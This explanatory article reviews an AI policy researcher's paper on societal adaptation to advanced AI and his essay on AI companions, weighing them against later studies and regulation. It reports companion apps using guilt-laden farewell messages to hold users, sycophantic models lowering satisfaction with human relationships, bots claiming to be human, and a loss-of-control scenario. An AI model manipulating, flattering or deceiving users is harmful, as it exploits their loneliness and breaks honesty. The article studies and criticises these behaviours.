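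The paper ends with nine recommendations. Three are about understanding the risks. Governments should fund work to measure and predict them, make sure outside experts can examine important decisions by AI companies, and set up incident reporting. Another three are about implementation: releasing advanced systems in stages, teaching the public and decision-makers what AI can do, and punishing known harmful uses. The last three are to use AI for defence, cooperate internationally and put enough money into adaptation.

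Staged release shows how much the two approaches depend on each other. It slows diffusion, so it is a capability-modifying intervention by the paper's definitions, but its purpose here is to give society time to adapt. The recommendation on defensive AI also depends on a delay. Defenders gain an advantage if the newest systems can find and fix flaws before widely available ones can exploit them. For this to work, defenders need early access, and the repairs must reach hospitals, power companies and other slow-moving organisations in time. Bernardi went on to study cyber defence in his next fellowship, at IAPS.

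### Can society adapt fast enough?

Bernardi's favourite precedent is road safety. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles for much of the 20th century, but began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. The example shows that a society can make a technology safer without giving it up, but also that this can take decades.

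Bernardi and colleagues concede much of this. They note that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, and that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them. They add that some damage could be hard to reverse. For example, a large shock to the labour market could cause political instability that is harder to deal with than the early stages of automation would have been.

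"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" recommends gathering information early and preparing before a capability spreads. It cites the AI Cyber Challenge, through which the US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws became widespread. But early preparation needs decent forecasts, and forecasts have often underestimated the speed of AI progress. For a 2025 GovAI publication, researchers asked biology experts and forecasters how growing AI capabilities would affect the risk of an epidemic. They found that language models had already passed capability thresholds that the experts had not expected until after 2030. A government that had planned around those expectations would have been at least five years late. This weakens the paper's recommendation, although it also makes the case for starting now more urgent.

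Biology is also a good test of the worry that some harms have no remedy. GovAI's Luca Righetti estimated what would happen if AI enabled many more science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it. If the share able to synthesise one rose by 10 percentage points, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Eleven reviewers reached similar central estimates, all with high uncertainty. Compensation can't help the people who die, so society would have to rely almost entirely on avoidance and defence, or on limiting the capability itself.

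The same is true of the worst version of losing control. "Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" suggests that government agencies could "bust" harmful AI decision-makers, much as antitrust agencies act against companies that harm consumers. That is plausible for a badly run AI system in a company, but it assumes that people still have the power to remove the system, which they would have lost in the catastrophic case.

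### Could adaptation excuse unsafe releases?

If developers expect society to cope with whatever they release, they have less reason to be careful. In a statement on the paper's possible adverse effects, Bernardi and his co-authors say their main concern is that readers will take the paper as a call to put less weight on capability-modifying interventions. They call those interventions crucially important and write that successful adaptation should not give developers free rein to make risky deployment decisions.

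This makes their position clear but does not change anyone's incentives. A company earns the revenue from releasing a model early, while schools, banks and hospitals pay for much of the adaptation. They recommend that governments, philanthropists and private organisations fund adaptation, but do not say how to divide the cost. Making developers pay a share might help, since they would then have a reason to consider the costs before release. Bernardi did list "Who's responsible for which parts of AI resilience?" as a topic for a future Substack post.

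### Who has used the framework

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" acknowledges similar earlier proposals. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had urged researchers to consider how society defends itself against the misuse of AI, and Séb Krier had discussed using the most advanced models to improve those defences. The paper describes its own scope as wider because it also covers accidents, gradual social effects and loss of control. Its division into avoidance, defence and remedy seems to be the more useful contribution, because it helps people search for measures they might otherwise miss, although it doesn't show which ones are worth funding.

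Organisations that Bernardi had worked with have most clearly taken up the ideas so far. GovAI included the paper among its highlighted research for 2024. BlueDot recorded an audio version of Bernardi's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* as course material. An episode list for another BlueDot reading, Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, includes a description that closely matches the paper. The ideas have reached people entering the field, but this is weak evidence that they have influenced governments.

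Governments were interested in similar questions. The British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships* for 2025 included a placement with the UK's AI Safety Institute that listed "societal resilience" as a possible research topic. The placement description does not cite the paper, and the overlap could just reflect how common the idea had become.

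## Policy research after GovAI, from 2024

Bernardi's next fellowship was at IAPS, a US think tank. His IAPS profile gives no dates but describes the adaptation paper as recent, so he probably started in 2024. He planned to look for proposals governments could act on to help society adapt, and to work out what the UK and the US could learn from each other's AI policy. Until then, he had mostly worked on policy in the UK. The profile lists no publications from the fellowship, so it is unclear how far he got with either aim.

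He also started a Substack newsletter on AI governance. Sidestack's directory entry for it, *Achieving AI Resilience*, describes it as approaching the subject through societal adaptation and resilience. In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, the post that restates the 2024 paper, Bernardi promised to write about who is responsible for which parts of resilience, real-world projects that build it, and "defensive accelerationism", the idea that people should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. It is unclear whether any of these posts appeared.

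Bernardi's latest known biography comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect people and society. It describes him as an independent AI policy researcher who has worked with IAPS and GovAI. The biography is undated but features an essay he published in 2025, so it dates from that year or later. No later role is documented, though he may have moved on since.

### What an AI companion is

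The essay is *Friends for sale: the rise and risks of AI companions*. Hoocup's reading list on the subject, *Related Articles*, reprints the essay's opening. Bernardi defines companions as AI assistants with a persona, designed to give emotional support, show empathy and ask users personal questions without waiting for a prompt. They communicate through text, voice notes and pictures. Unlike an ordinary assistant, a companion might ask how a user's job interview went.

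Most AI companions run on a language model instructed to play a persona and given some record of earlier conversations. Users can usually start for free, but Scientific American reports that paid versions typically cost $10–20 a month and that some apps charge for certain relationship types, such as a romantic partner. The company decides how long the companion exists. One user, whom the magazine calls Mike, lost his companion Anne when the app Soulmate closed in 2023, and told a researcher he hoped she could come back.

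Bernardi wrote that Snapchat's My AI had over 150 million users, Replika an estimated 25 million and the Chinese chatbot Xiaoice 660 million. He expected use to grow as the stigma around it faded and as companies added better memory and live video.

The totals probably overstate how many people have an AI friend. Snapchat added My AI to an app that people already used for other things. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), which takes its Snapchat figure from the Ada Lovelace Institute, compares the 150 million My AI users with 850 million Snapchat users overall. Fewer than one in five Snapchat users therefore used My AI, and many of them presumably used it for quick answers rather than companionship.

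But Bernardi was right about the direction. Dear reports in *Cuddling up to the computer* that Replika now claims more than 40 million users. She also cites the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), which found that a third of a UK sample had used AI for emotional support and social interaction, and nearly one in ten did so weekly. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) reports that 52% of US teenagers use companions at least a few times a month.

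### Does the business model work against users?

Much of Bernardi's argument rests on the incentives of AI companion companies, which are for-profit and try to maximise engagement by offering endless attention, patience and empathy. He compares them to social media companies, which tend to offer what people can't resist more than what they need. He asks how far maximising engagement conflicts with healthy relationships and useful products.

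More engagement doesn't automatically mean more profit, since a subscriber pays the same fee whether they chat for one hour or ten. But the company loses that fee when the subscriber cancels, so it has good reason to make its product hard to leave.

The best evidence that companies act on this came later in 2025. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 real farewells on companion apps and ran four preregistered experiments. They found that apps often answered a goodbye with an emotional message designed to keep the person talking, for instance by making them feel guilty. According to Harvard University's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), these messages sometimes increased engagement after the goodbye up to 14-fold, though from a low starting point, since someone who has just said goodbye would normally write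 very little more.

In the experiments, curiosity and anger were better explanations than enjoyment for why people stayed, which fits Bernardi's distinction between what people can't resist and what they need. But the same messages also made people more inclined to quit the app altogether. A company that cared about long-term revenue might therefore drop the most manipulative messages without regulation, although it would still have a reason to keep those that users didn't notice.

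Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, make an argument close to Bernardi's. They describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox", in which companies sell AI companions as a source of connection but design some of them to deepen dependence. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen without companies intending it. Developers typically train models to win approval in short, separate conversations, but people then use them for months. A model trained this way may learn to exploit people's need for social connection because doing so gets good ratings.

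### Companions and loneliness

Bernardi also considers possible benefits for mental health. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) lists several reasons to like AI companions: they don't judge, they let people practise social situations, and they are available to older people and to those who struggle to get mental health care.

In experiments described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas and three colleagues found that AI companions reduced momentary feelings of loneliness over a day and over a week. Feeling heard by the AI mattered most, and instructing it to be friendly and caring helped people feel that way.

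A two-week trial with students gave a less encouraging result. Some texted with a chatbot, some texted with a first-year student they didn't know, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that the chatbot left students in a better mood than journaling did. But when the students repeated a standard loneliness questionnaire on day 15, only those who had texted another student were less lonely.

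These findings are compatible, because a conversation with a chatbot can make someone feel better that evening without changing how lonely they are in general. However, the student trial compared the chatbot with a willing human partner, which many people who turn to AI companions don't have.

In August 2026, Stanford researchers published a study of people who use Character.AI, a popular app for talking to invented characters. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, which seems to describe an earlier version of the same work, explains the method. The researchers asked more than 1,000 users why and how intensively they used the app, how much they disclosed, how many close relationships they had and how they felt. They also used a language model, GPT-4o, to classify people's own descriptions of their use, because someone who ticks "entertainment" may actually use the app for company.

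People with few offline relationships who used chatbots for emotional support had lower well-being. According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), the users who confided most had the lowest well-being. Yutong Zhang, who led the study, compared AI companionship to a snack or junk food.

Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) says vulnerable users felt lonelier after seeking support. A survey of this kind can't really establish that order, because people who already feel bad have more reason to confide in a chatbot. The same problem affects an analysis by MIT and OpenAI of millions of ChatGPT messages, which linked heavier daily use with loneliness. MIT Media Lab's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging* notes that heavier use could be causing loneliness or loneliness could be causing heavier use.

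### Do companions make human relationships harder?

Besides loneliness, Bernardi is concerned that people who get used to an idealised relationship might become less capable of real ones, since real friends are sometimes busy, bored or annoyed.

The Conversation's *1 in 3 people are lonely* describes a survey of 387 people in which those who felt more supported by AI felt less supported by close friends. This early evidence was only suggestive, because people who already had unsupportive friends may have turned to AI.

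To get closer to the cause, researchers at Aalto University in Finland compared the language in nearly 2,000 Replika users' public Reddit posts from the year before they first mentioned the app with that from the year after, and matched them with similar users. In Broke Girl in the City's *AI Companion*, Talayeh Aledavood of Aalto says that unconditional support from a companion makes human relationships seem more costly, and that "Over time, people stop reaching out." Matching accounts for some differences between people, but not for private events, such as a break-up that leads someone to download Replika and also changes how they write.

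Random assignment avoids this problem. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran five preregistered studies of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter people and agree with them. The studies had 3,075 participants and included a three-week study of a representative US sample. According to the newsletter post *New study*, participants in the three-week study talked about difficult personal situations, such as ending a friendship, four times a week. Each had a sycophantic model, a neutral model, a model that challenged them, or no AI.

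By the end of the study, people who had used the sycophantic model were almost as likely to take personal problems to AI as to close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their interactions with other people. This is the strongest support for Bernardi's argument so far, because the researchers assigned participants to the models.

The three-week study still doesn't show that people lose an ability. Someone who finds friends less satisfying may be as able as ever to listen to them or settle an argument. The effect could also fade with the novelty or grow over several years, and three weeks is too short to tell which. There is also some evidence of benefit. Axios cites a Stanford study in which autistic adults practised conversations with Noora, a specialised chatbot, and developed empathy skills that carried over to real life. But Noora's designers built it for practice, whereas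 a companion app sells companionship itself.

Bernardi's broadest claim, that sycophantic companions could weaken social cohesion, remains mostly untested. It is plausible, since people who hear constant agreement may become less willing to tolerate disagreement from others. But Ibrahim and colleagues measured close relationships, and a fall in satisfaction with friends does not establish that society is more divided.

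### How the essay differs from the adaptation paper

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* is mainly about capabilities that might soon spread, and the harm in its examples happens at a fairly clear moment, such as when a password is stolen or the power goes out. AI companions, by contrast, already had hundreds of millions of users when Bernardi wrote about them. He mentions the recent death of a child who used one, but thinks coverage of such tragedies leaves out the broader effects on society.

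Those effects would build up through ordinary use. Suppose someone talks to an AI companion for an hour every evening and sees friends a little less each month. No single conversation does damage, and even after a year neither the user nor the company would have an incident to report. The incident reporting that Bernardi and his co-authors recommended in 2024 would therefore miss this. Finding it would take studies that follow people for years and compare them with similar people who don't use companions.

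The possible responses also differ, because a company that makes AI companions can change its product, for example by letting people leave when they say goodbye. Bernardi therefore wrote the essay to inform both people's choices and the development of more helpful products.

### What regulators have done

Bernardi complained that adoption was running ahead of public debate. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge made much the same complaint about policymakers that October.

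Part of the difficulty in the UK is that the Online Safety Act was written mainly for social media and search engines. A private chat between one person and a bot may count as neither, and *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* concluded in July 2025 that the Act missed many companions. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, published *Artificial Intimacy* on 24 November 2026. It presents a discussion paper and other evidence on how people in the UK use companions and what this could mean for online safety, but the discussion paper doesn't impose any new duties.

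The European consumer organisation BEUC and a law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris tested Replika, Character.AI and My AI together. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) identifies gaps in EU law and singles out memory, emotional mirroring, human-like design and constant availability as the features that create lasting attachments. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked companion bots in November 2026 whether they were human, and two characters on Character.AI said yes. One was playing Oscar Wilde, so few users would take its answer literally, but the other's answer is more believable.

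Regulators also have to decide which products to cover. Bernardi treats companions as a distinct type of assistant, but recent work challenges this. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) rejects the distinction for policy purposes, although it finds that most documented emotional harms involved romance, intimacy or mental health support. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) question the assumption that people seek emotional support from AI deliberately, and think dependence can grow out of routine use. If so, a law that covered only apps sold as companions would miss someone who first asks ChatGPT to fix an email and later talks to it about their marriage.

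Companies and researchers are at least discussing design. The Stanford report *AI Companions* (2026) came out of a November 2025 workshop that the university organised with Anthropic. Staff from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI took part in the workshop.

China has gone further and is restricting AI companions. A therapist interviewed in TechRadar's *‘No wonder people are turning to it’* warned that a ban could make loneliness worse. The student trial suggests that a ban would have some downside, since the chatbot improved people's mood. It also suggests that connecting lonely people with each other would help them more than either a ban or a better chatbot.
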